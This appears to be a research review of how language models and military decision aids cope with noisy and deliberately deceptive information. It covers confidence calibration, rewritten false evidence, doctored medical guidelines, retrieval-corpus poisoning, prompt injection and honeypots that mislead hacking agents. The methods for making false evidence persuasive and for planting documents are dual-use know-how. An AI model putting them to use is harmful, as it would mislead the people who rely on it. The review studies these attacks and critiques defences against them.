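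Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence using the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers, not a percentage that it wrote. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should be in its first answer after receiving the advice. The table shows how many percentage points the confidence of the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, was above or below that ideal.

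| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched to the other option 85% of the time after contrary advice. On average, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect (1.1 times). Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which made the advice worthless, Gemma kept its answer more often than not only if its initial confidence was above about 77%. With an adviser that was right 60% of the time, this threshold rose to 92%, although a model that starts 92% confident should still be 88% confident after such an adviser disagrees.

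When its first answer was visible, Gemma switched only 39% of the time. Seeing the answer added no evidence, but it raised Gemma's confidence by about as much as a useful new report might have. Gemma seems to have counted its first answer twice. But when the researchers said the first answer came from another model, Gemma switched about equally often whether that answer was visible (33%) or hidden (31%). GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. GPT-4o gave too much weight to contrary advice as well, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities.

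These results conflict less with *NOVA* than they seem to, because the two studies measured confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the model's first answer, even after the model had abandoned it, whereas Liu and colleagues measured confidence in the final answer. Suppose a model is 80% confident in A, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses B. The model's odds for A should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, which is 63% confidence. If its confidence instead falls by 2.58 times as many percentage points, it ends up 37% confident in A and switches to B with 63% confidence. Kumaran and colleagues would record this as underconfidence in A, while Liu and colleagues would record it as overconfidence in B, which is right only 37% of the time.

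Other differences probably matter too. Models tend to write high percentages whatever the question, but Kumaran and colleagues corrected their model's probabilities for overconfidence before the test. They also gave the model the adviser's supposed accuracy and explicitly invited it to change its answer. In *NOVA*, the passages contradicted one another rather than an earlier answer from the model, and nothing indicated which were reliable.

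Whether the system sees its own earlier estimate could therefore matter to a staff that updates an assessment during the day. A system that sees the estimate may keep it too long and become more confident with each rereading. If the staff removes the estimate and asks again, one contrary report may move the system too far. Testing each question only once would not reveal either problem.

### Consistent answers that give way

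Another way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy on these questions from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other "agents" in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

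The same training produces all of a model's answers, so thirty identical answers from one model are not thirty independent reports. They show that the model gives the answer reliably without contrary evidence, but not how it will respond to such evidence. Xu and colleagues measured confidence only before adding the misleading context, so their result is about whether high initial confidence predicts resistance, not whether the model remained confident while it was wrong.

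The main experiments used four models and usually milder interference. Some of the misleading text was false, such as a wrong answer from another agent, and some was true but about the wrong person. For example, a question about Newton might follow several correct facts about Leibniz. With one misleading item from other agents, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to between 71 and 82%, depending on its knowledge of the subject, which Xu and colleagues measured with roughly eight related questions per fact. Accuracy stayed at 88% for the 5% of facts whose related questions the model answered best and fell to 49% for the 5% where it answered them worst, though each group had only 36 questions.

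As the number of opposing agents rose from one to ten, accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on the less well-known facts and from 90% to 80% on the better-known ones. A single agent that gave the right answer helped considerably. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. When the misleading text came from a named source, it cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the better-known facts from 85% to 66%. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped. Larger models were not clearly better at keeping to the facts they knew less well. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between well-known and less well-known facts showed no clear trend from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

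The model is wrong to change its answer in response to new text here, because its first answer was right and the facts never change. But a decision-support system has to change its assessment when a new report shows that the launcher has moved. If an engineer runs a system thirty times on the same reports and gets the same assessment each time, that shows the system is repeatable, but not that its assessment would stay the same if one plausible false report were added.

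### Where the stated number comes from

A language model may state 90% confidence when it is often wrong because it has information about its own errors but doesn't use it when it writes the percentage. Another possible explanation is that it has no such information. Two studies of the calculations inside language models support the first explanation, at least for questions that the models answer from memory.

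Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict something about the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

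The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. The cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposed. This alone is weak evidence, since two patterns can be geometrically unrelated but still tend to rise and fall together. Comparing two ways of asking gives stronger evidence. The patterns for confidence and accuracy became somewhat aligned (up to +0.26) when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but opposed (down to −0.63) when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. Most systems that attach a percentage to a written assessment would ask for it in the second way.

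Miao and Ungar also changed the model's stated confidence directly, by adding the pattern for high confidence to its internal numbers or subtracting it. On mathematics problems, this raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 99% or lowered it to 23%. The model was only rating its confidence in these tests, not solving the problems, so the rating could change even if the model's knowledge of mathematics did not. They propose reading the model's internal estimate of accuracy and adjusting its stated confidence to match, and report that this improves calibration by a factor of four to seven.

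In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two models of about 3 billion parameters answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and asked for the rating again. The rating sometimes fell sharply, which means the model had been much more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. By comparing the model's internal calculations for the two answers, the researchers traced the extra confidence to a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers. Removing the main connections between these components eliminated 74 to 79% of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones.

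Adjusting ten of these components lowered one model's ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11. In the other model, overwriting their output with an average value lowered it from 0.57 to 0.02. However, a model can also get a very low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. Zhao and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which penalises this. The Brier score was worse for the intervention with an ECE of 0.02 (0.161) than for a gentler one with an ECE of 0.06 (0.146). The stronger intervention therefore probably removed some of the differences in confidence that helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

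Neither study gave the models conflicting documents, so it is only a plausible guess that the same mechanism kept confidence steady in *NOVA*. The repair would also be limited in military use, because the internal signal tracks whether the model is likely to answer a question correctly from what it learned in training. If an adversary has built a convincing decoy, the model may read every report correctly and have no internal sign that its conclusion is wrong.

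### Training models to lower their confidence

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the models' stated confidence by training them on their own best responses. For each question, a model received three passages of known kinds and produced 16 responses. In each one, it had to judge whether each passage could answer the question, decide whether the passages agreed, apply a set of rules, and then give an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged a passage or ignored the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. After further filtering, 1,945 of each model's 96,000 responses remained as training examples.

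The table shows ECE on passages written for the test, averaged over the four question sets. The middle column is for models that had no extra training but received the same rules in the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek version of Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
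| DeepSeek version of Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Training lowered ECE by 11 percentage points on average, and the rules alone lowered it by about half as much. But the rules alone also lowered AUROC in three of the four models, so they seem to have reduced those models' confidence in general without making it a better guide to which answers were wrong. Training raised AUROC in all four, with the largest rise in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.75. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same answers and percentages without the written reasoning, average ECE was no better than with an ordinary prompt.

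The improvement carried over to passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. With one search program, average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30, a gain that Liu and colleagues report as both 39.0% (relative) and 19.1% (in percentage points). Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three models and fell by about 5 in Llama, whose calibration had improved most on the written passages. On those passages, all four models were still above 0.25, the level Liu and colleagues cite as unsatisfactory.

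The trained models may also have learned how often passages are false in this training set. If a model often picks the wrong side when training passages conflict, low confidence is right on average for those questions. The same confidence would be too low in a war where most contradictions come from one careless observer among several good ones, and it might still be too high where an adversary controls most of the sources. A military staff would have to recalibrate the models on its own reports, and do so again whenever the adversary changed its methods.

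Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer to a question whatever text surrounds it. On 100 newly taught facts, the model was right 61% of the time when the context was misleading, compared with 31 to 33% after two more common kinds of training. Training for consistent answers suits facts that don't change, but it could do harm in a system that has to learn from incoming reports where a launcher is now, because the model would also resist true corrections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such training could protect false beliefs in the same way.

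### Falling back on what the model already knows

One of the rules behind *NOVA* is a poor fit for military reports. Under this rule, a model given contradictory passages should give roughly the answer and confidence it would have given without any. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three passages named three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. The untrained model picked a wrong one with 80% confidence. The trained model stated that the passages conflicted and that it would not rely on them, and gave 10% confidence.

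Memory can help a model answer questions about a television series, which it may well have read about in training, but not work out where a launcher is today. If an adversary puts a decoy in the kind of place where the model already expects launchers, relying on that expectation could reinforce the deception.

The rule also discards good evidence. Suppose the system starts with a 50% estimate that a launcher is present, then ten independent sources, each right 80% of the time, report a launcher and one reports none. The probability of a launcher is now above 99.99%, but because one report disagrees, the system would ignore all eleven and return to 50%. An adversary who knew this would need to control only one source to cancel the rest, compared with more than a third of the sources in the fusion models discussed earlier.

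Liu and colleagues acknowledge that contradictory passages may contain the right answer and that a model's knowledge may be out of date, especially when the answer changes over time. They defend the rule as a cautious way to set confidence when a model can't tell which passage is right, rather than as the best way to find the answer. But the models' confidence in answers from memory wasn't well calibrated even on the study's encyclopaedic questions. Before training, the four models had an average ECE of 0.54 to 0.68 without any passages, compared with 0.41 to 0.58 with retrieved ones.

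A military version could still have the model identify the conflict but change what it does next. The model could start from the staff's estimate from before the conflicting reports arrived, weigh each report by its source's track record, and tell the commander which reports disagree. If the sources had no track records, two contradictory reports should leave the estimate roughly unchanged. Testing this would require conflicting reports about invented places.

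## Experiments with deliberately false information

Noise and deception can put the same number of false reports into a system but affect it differently. Suppose five observers each say which of five barns holds a launcher, and three of them are wrong. The correct barn gets two votes, so a wrong barn outvotes it only if all three mistaken observers name the same one. If their mistakes are unrelated and every wrong barn is equally likely, this happens one time in 16. An adversary who controls the three observers can make it happen every time. An adversary can also test a lie in private and wait to use it until it looks convincing.

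In the experiments described so far, most false reports were random substitutions or text that a model wrote once. Some experiments in news, medicine and computer security come closer to simulating a real opponent.

### Evidence rewritten until it convinces

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) presents MISBELIEF, a set of 4,800 false claims, each with false supporting evidence. GPT-4.1 turned each of 1,600 real news articles, on subjects such as health, sport and crime, into three false claims, ranging from an obvious falsehood to one that stayed close to the article but changed its conclusion. It also drafted three short pieces of evidence for each claim, then criticised and rewrote them up to five times.

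One of the false claims was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The evidence for this claim began as a comment from someone surprised to hear it. After three rewrites, it had become a report that astronomers had explained on Chile's national broadcaster how the disruption would happen.

The models rated each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). These are the average scores for the hardest claims:

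| Model | No evidence | First drafts | One rewrite | Three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

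The first drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more doubtful. The first rewrite produced most of the rise in belief. After three rewrites, GPT-5 rejected only 26% of the hardest claims, compared with 95% when it was given no evidence, even though the researchers counted a neutral score of 3 as a rejection. A test that used only first drafts would have greatly underestimated what a determined opponent could do. GPT-4.1 criticised the drafts without access to the other models' responses, so an adversary who could test lies on the target system might do better still.

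Rewriting made the evidence more specific. Over three rewrites, the share of items that mentioned a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five large news organisations rose from 1% to 27%. Schuster and colleagues had found that models give more weight to text with a named source, and an adversary can invent that name.

Across all the claims, belief rose by an average of 93%. This percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's score for the easiest claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but 2.86 still indicates disbelief.

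Wan and colleagues also conclude that larger models can be easier to deceive, because Qwen2.5 72B had higher belief scores for the false claims than the 32B version. But the larger model's scores were already higher without any evidence, and the false evidence then raised its score for the hardest claims by less (1.29 points against 1.79). Their conclusion that reasoning increased belief is better supported. Qwen-Turbo's score for the hardest claims started at about the same level with and without reasoning, but rose by 2.02 points with it and 1.27 without it. In earlier experiments, reasoning helped models choose between contradictory documents. This experiment gave them no contradiction to find, so reasoning may mostly have built on the false evidence.

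### How much the models should have believed

The models saw each claim with only its false evidence. An illustration in the paper suggests that false evidence works even when contradictory facts are readily available, but the models received none in this experiment. The instructions also asked them to judge each claim on the evidence provided, so their belief should rise when all of that evidence supports the claim.

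Two misinformation experts also found most of the evidence plausible. They rated 200 items without looking anything up and judged 89.5% of them credible, meaning a score of at least 3 out of 5. The rating guide described a 3 as somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing. A careful reader who saw three such items would probably have raised their estimate too.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5 didn't give the evidence much weight. If a score of 1 means a probability of 0% and a score of 5 means 100%, its average for the hardest claims rose from about 24% to 73%. This multiplies the odds by nearly 9, as would three independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of about 2 each, compared with a ratio of 4 for an observer who is right 80% of the time.

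The three items weren't independent, because one model wrote them all to support the same claim, but GPT-5 had no way to detect this. A single refined item raised its score by 85% and three raised it by about 120%, so the second and third items added fairly little. GPT-5 may have partly allowed for the items not being independent, or the score may have had less room to rise after the first item.

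To find out whether the models were gullible, the researchers would also have needed to give them true claims with true evidence. If belief rose by the same amount for true and false claims, the models couldn't tell real evidence from false. Without this comparison, a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect result on MISBELIEF.

The models might have accepted GPT-4.1's invented claims because they had no prior information about those stories. A second test addressed this possibility by using claims from 16 existing collections that GPT-4.1 could recognise as false without any evidence. Refined evidence still raised GPT-5's average score from 1.65 to 3.02 after three rewrites.

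### From false belief to bad advice

A false belief does harm only if it affects a decision. Wan and colleagues picked 800 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a claim until it saw the false evidence. They asked it for related practical advice, such as whether to get vaccinated. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of these cases. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figure was 37.6%.

The paper's introduction describes the 29% as cases where cautious advice became riskier. The test counted any change in advice that GPT-5 itself judged substantial, although the researchers report that the change was often from cautious to potentially harmful advice. The 29% also covers only cases where the evidence had changed GPT-5's judgment of the claim. That happened for just over half of all the claims, so if the 800 cases are typical, the evidence would change GPT-5's advice for about one claim in six.

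In the other 71% of cases, GPT-5 gave much the same advice despite its false belief. That result might be less reassuring for a targeting system, because a recommendation to strike a barn may depend mainly on whether there is a launcher beside it, while advice about vaccination depends on much more than one news story.

### Warning a model about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. Before a model weighs the evidence, a second model, the analyst, reads each item and describes how it might change people's belief in the claim. If the item implies the claim is true, or seems to have a hidden purpose, the analyst adds a warning. The reasoning is that an item's purpose may be visible even when nobody can check its facts.

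The warnings helped. With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's average belief score for the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, and it rejected 64% of them instead of 26%. GPT-4.1 had written the false evidence, which may have helped it detect that evidence. The score fell only to 3.37 with GPT-5 itself as the analyst, and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5 72B. A staff can't expect to have the same model as its adversary, so these smaller effects are probably a better guide to how much warnings would help in practice. In every case, the score was still higher than it had been with no evidence at all.

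This defence is weak because honest evidence also implies that a claim is true. Real footage of a launcher supports the claim that a launcher is there, so an analyst that follows these instructions might attach a warning to it. The researchers did not test the defence on true claims.

The value of a warning depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it appears on false items divided by the rate at which it appears on true ones. If warnings appear on 99% of false items and 10% of true ones, the ratio is about 10, and a reader should take them seriously. If they appear on 99% of both, the ratio is 1 and they carry no information. The experiment provides evidence only about false items, so the defence may just make a model doubt everything. That would help an adversary who wants a commander to ignore true reports.

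### A true document beside a doctored one

Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, included the true version that MISBELIEF lacked. They wrote 500 hospital cases and, for each, gave 21 models an authentic treatment guideline and a copy with one harmful or misleading change, such as a wrong dose or a deleted warning. The models had to choose which version to trust and state their confidence.

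The models chose the doctored version 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly 78.2% of the time, and the worst did so 44.0% of the time.

The order of the guidelines mattered more than their content. Models chose whichever came first about 73% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic version came first and in 36.7% when the doctored version did. In a system that retrieves documents, a search program usually sets the order, so an adversary whose document ranks first might also gain this advantage.

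The models' error rate depended heavily on the type of change. They chose the doctored guideline 11.9% of the time when it was labelled out of date, but 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning. A guideline with a deleted warning may contain no false statement, so a reader can detect the deception only by comparing it with the full version. The models had both versions, yet in 67% of their wrong choices they described the two as equivalent.

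These figures for individual changes need some caution because their totals add up to about 12,000 choices, but the models made only 10,500. The paper may have counted some guidelines under more than one type of change, although it describes each as having only one.

The three reasoning models were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the other 18. Unlike in MISBELIEF, reasoning seems to have helped here, probably because the models had a true document to compare with the false one. But even DeepSeek Reasoner did worse than chance on missing warnings and wrong doses.

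The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of which choices were wrong. It averaged 75% for right choices and 65% for wrong ones, or about 71% overall, well above the models' 59% accuracy. Only two of the 21 models were clearly more confident when they were right. GPT-4.1 Nano stated at least 90% confidence in 85% of its wrong choices.

The models had to choose one guideline, so they had no good way to be cautious. In 8.5% of their wrong choices, they wrote that neither guideline answered the medical question but still picked one. The paper reports no results from doctors on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much better a person would have done.

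### One false detail in a longer record

An adversary may be able to alter only one line of a record. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented test, sign or illness. One example was a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*.

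Six models treated an invented detail as real and elaborated on it in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best-performing model, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most probable answer each time made no significant difference, so the errors don't seem to come from random variation in the output.

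These rates measure how often models accept an invented detail, not how often the mistake would harm a patient. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) criticises measures that count all unsupported statements equally. A false citation and a false treatment protocol would have very different effects on a doctor who relied on them. In a military summary, misnaming a barn would matter less than wrongly stating that nobody lives in it.

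An invented blood test should also be relatively easy to detect, because a well-informed reader might know it doesn't exist. A real adversary would more likely choose something plausible. A later study in *The Lancet Digital Health* put one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus.

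Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall and almost 47% of those in discharge notes. HLTH puts the study at nine models and over a million prompts, while Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, puts it at 20 models and over 3 million. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

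It is reasonable to give a discharge note more weight than a social media post, since hospital records are usually more accurate. But any false information that someone puts in the record then gets the same extra weight. An army that favors its own logistics reports would be vulnerable in the same way if an adversary could alter them.

Some attacks also contain instructions to the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested such attacks, some of which used fake guidelines and research summaries. The attacks produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations. This is a serious weakness, but the result doesn't show how persuasive the fake evidence would have been without the instructions.

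### False documents in a searchable collection

An adversary can also attack a system that retrieves documents by getting a false document into the collection it searches. This doesn't require access to the model or to the user's question. The document has to rank highly enough for the search program to retrieve it, and the model then has to base its answer on it.

Zou and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of this attack on language models in 2025, with PoisonedRAG. According to *TRIS* (2026), five false documents per question were enough to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

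Five false documents in a collection of a million make up only 0.0005% of it, but if the search program returns the five best matches, they may fill all five places. The model would then never see the true documents, so it would find no contradictions even if it could handle them perfectly.

Later researchers have worked on attacks that need fewer documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one false document per question. This makes the attack harder, because if the search program returns five passages, the other four can be true. *ToxicRAG* acknowledges a flaw in its measure of retrieval, which counts a success whenever the search returns any planted document, even one written for a different question. The resulting figures can overstate how often the intended document reaches the model.

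*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) cites two attacks designed to shift the opinions in a system's answers. Intelligence staff might find such a shift harder to notice than a wrong location, because there is no single false statement to check.

### An autonomous agent among decoys

In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the documents the models read. An agent that gathers its own information could, in principle, check what it finds. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that break into web applications. The defenders used a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders, to deceive the agents.

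A language model analyzed each application in advance and planned false pages, passwords and keys. When a visitor interacted with one of these or attacked a page that the model had identified as vulnerable, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contained another false secret.

The main attacker was ARTEX, a program that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions. It ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its instructions told it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them. The researchers searched its output for a secret in each of 110 valid runs with decoys, and in 55 of them the value they extracted was one that the defenders had planted:

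- in 30 runs, ARTEX reported the value as genuine
- in 7, it recorded the value but questioned it
- in 18, the value appeared only in raw output and ARTEX never recorded it

ARTEX therefore accepted 30 of the 37 planted values it recorded. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had not broken into either the real application or the copy, so a decoy alone produced the false finding.

ARTEX treated information as suspect only when the information failed a consistency check. In one run, a page returned the same secret for every request, even those that should have failed, and ARTEX concluded that the page was untrustworthy.

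Ten of ARTEX's reports called some item a decoy or trap, but five of these still presented another planted value as genuine. In one case, ARTEX found a password and a secret key in the same file. The password didn't work, so ARTEX called it a decoy, but it reported the key as real. Because both came from the same file, evidence that the password was false should have lowered confidence in the key. Roh and colleagues didn't reconstruct the order in which ARTEX found the items, so they can't say how discovering one decoy affected the way it treated the next.

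A second attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, submitted no planted secret in 80 runs with decoys. This doesn't prove that it was better than ARTEX at recognising them. Its instructions asked it to note any decoys, and it had to write down the secret it believed was real, whereas the researchers extracted ARTEX's answer automatically. The two attackers also used different software around their models.

The defence still worked against Opus, which broke into 26 of 40 applications without it and 5 of 40 with it. A deceptive system can therefore defeat an agent that never reports a false secret. It is unclear how much of the drop was due to the decoys, because attacks on the pages identified as vulnerable also triggered the router, and the researchers didn't test those detection rules by themselves.

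The count of 30 false reports is also approximate. The researchers captured only one value per run, so they could have missed others. One reviewer, assisted by a language model, decided whether each report had questioned its value, and nobody checked these decisions independently.

### Decoys and camouflage in images

Adversaries can deceive a camera or radar without tampering with software, by building a false launcher or hiding a real one. The image experiments described earlier did not involve deliberate deception, but they suggest that a recogniser that relies on backgrounds, as Shaya's network did, might be easier to fool with a decoy placed where launchers usually park.

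An adversary could also move a real launcher to new terrain, where the recognisers in *ATRNet-STAR* lost most of their accuracy. The vehicles in those tests were not hidden, so the results don't measure how well camouflage works. Still, an average over many kinds of terrain would understate the danger, because an adversary can choose the terrain where the recogniser does worst.

Those recognisers would also have had to label a plywood launcher as one of their 40 vehicle types, since "decoy" was not an option. A proper test would photograph real launchers, decoys and hidden launchers in the same places. It would report both how often the recogniser accepted a decoy as real and how often it missed a real launcher, because a program can avoid accepting decoys by rejecting every doubtful image, including those that show real launchers.

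### How much of the information the adversary controlled

The experiments gave the deceiver very different advantages:

| Study | What the deceiver controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | All three items of evidence | GPT-5 accepted 74% of the hardest false claims |
| Omar and colleagues (2026) | One of two guidelines | Models chose it 41% of the time |
| Omar and colleagues (2025) | One detail in a patient's case | Models elaborated on it 66% of the time without a warning |
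| PoisonedRAG, as described in *TRIS* | Five documents per question | The model gave the attacker's answer over 90% of the time |
| Roh and colleagues | The decoys, and the copy that answered most requests | ARTEX reported a false secret in 27% of runs |

The experiments measure different things, so their results can't show exactly how success depends on the share of information that an adversary controls. The shares are also hard to compare. An invented blood test may be one line in a long case, but it is the only information there about that test. With the simpler of the two honeypots, the copy answered more than 90% of ARTEX's requests in a typical run, but much of what it returned was an accurate imitation of the real application.

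The share of false information can be even smaller if an adversary corrupts a model's training data instead of its reports. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which false medical information made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The 0.001% can't be compared with a share of reports, because training happens long before anyone asks the model about a particular village.

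How far an adversary can distort a decision depends on how much of the relevant information they control. The theoretical thresholds of 37.5 to 50% assume that the system receives reports from both honest and corrupted sources. A retrieval system may receive only corrupted reports on a given question, even if nearly all its documents come from honest sources. If only three documents in a million mention a village, an adversary who wrote those three controls everything the system can retrieve about it.

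Unlike the RAID experiments, none of these experiments included a human deceiver who changed tactics in response to the system. The adversary in MISBELIEF improved its evidence before the test began, and the decoys in the simpler honeypot followed a fixed plan. In a more elaborate version of the honeypot, a language model could add decoys during the attack. In the 51 comparable pairs of runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 17 times with that version and 10 times with the fixed plan. The difference could be due to chance, and the more elaborate version also used different rules for detecting attackers.

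## Experiments with human commanders and operators

Most of the experiments described so far involved no people, and WARBENCH did not compare its models with human officers. Twenty years ago, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded wargames in which retired officers tried to deceive an opposing human commander, who had the help of either a human staff or a fusion program.

### A staff and a program against human deceivers

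Kott and Milks describe trials in the RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) program, held about six months apart from 2004 to 2006. Each trial consisted of 20 to 30 wargames on a military combat simulator.

A typical game took place in a simulated city area 2 kilometres square. The "Blue" commander had five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, and the "Red" side had 20 teams of three fighters. Blue might have to rescue hostages or defend a government building. At the start, Blue knew the positions of only about 20 to 25% of the Red force. After that, it learned only what its soldiers and sensors could realistically have detected, such as fighters on a roof or gunfire from a window, and some observations could be wrong.

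Five or six retired officers usually commanded Red. They followed no script and used concealment, ambushes, civilian spies and deception. In half of the games, the Blue commander had a staff of four, ranging from senior non-commissioned officers to majors, who estimated where Red was and gave advice. In the other half, the commander had RAID instead. The Red officers couldn't tell which they were facing, as interviews afterwards confirmed.

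RAID used detailed models of weapons, tactics and terrain, down to doors and windows. Its Deception Reasoning Module estimated where unseen Red fighters were and what Red might be concealing or faking. Another part predicted Red's next actions, but the published comparison covers only Red's current positions.

### Measuring the error in metres

To compare the estimates, Kott and Milks adapted a measure of weapon accuracy. Points on a map mark where the staff or RAID estimated the Red teams to be. The error of the estimate is the smallest radius, in metres, at which circles of equal size around all the points contain half of the real Red teams.

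| | Human staff | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of estimates had an error no larger than | 115 m | 76 m |
| Share of estimates with an error of 50 m or less | 9.6% | 33.9% |

RAID's estimates were clearly closer by this measure, and both sets improved as the games went on.

However, the error depends only on the half of the Red teams that are closest to an estimated position. If RAID had placed ten of the 20 teams to within 76 metres and failed to locate the other ten, its error would still have been 76 metres, even if those ten were waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to contain 60% of the teams could have led to significantly different conclusions. The measure also doesn't penalise RAID for placing a team where there is none, which is the mistake a decoy is meant to cause.

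Some of the staff's error may have come from delay. The software logged RAID's estimates for every minute of the game, while the staff had to mark theirs on a screen and produced a new set about every 15 minutes. The 39-metre difference between 76 and 115 metres is about half a minute's walk. Delay is a disadvantage, because a commander may have to act on an old map, but it has little to do with whether the staff recognised a deception.

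### Why compare software with a staff

The trials applied Kott and Milks's argument, described earlier, that a system's error depends on the deceiver's skill as well as the software's quality. Suppose the software's error is 60 metres against a clumsy deceiver and 160 metres against a skilful one. If the test allows an error of up to 100 metres, the same software would pass in the first case and fail in the second. If a human staff's errors against the same deceivers are 100 and 200 metres, the software is 40 metres more accurate both times, and that advantage is a better measure of its quality than either error.

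The argument assumes that software and staff respond alike to each deception, which limits how much more accurate one can be than the other. If the software's estimate is always within 40 metres of the staff's, neither can be more than 40 metres closer to the truth than the other. A program that was far better than its staff would break the assumption, so its advantage might not carry over to the next deceiver.

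A deception that fools only the software would also make it fail, and with worse consequences. A plywood launcher might fool an image recogniser but not an officer who notices that no tracks lead up to it. The RAID games were unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because the Red officers didn't know when they were facing software, so they couldn't design a deception for it. Keeping them unaware made the comparison fair, but a real enemy may know which system it faces.

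The staff and RAID also never worked on the same battle, because each game had only one or the other and Red's free play made every game's reports different. Kott and Milks divided the games at random into two roughly comparable groups. This should balance the groups on average, but with 20 to 30 games per trial, chance could still have given one group easier battles, and they publish no margin of error.

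RAID is therefore good evidence that software can do at least as well as people under deception, at least when engineers build it for one narrow task and give it a module for reasoning about deception. A language model that summarises reports today has neither that module nor RAID's models of the battlefield, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with a staff. The trials also had no set of games without deception, so they can't show how much accuracy either side lost to it. The players sat in a comfortable conference room, and the researchers didn't try to reproduce the stress of battle, which might have harmed the staff's estimates more than RAID's.

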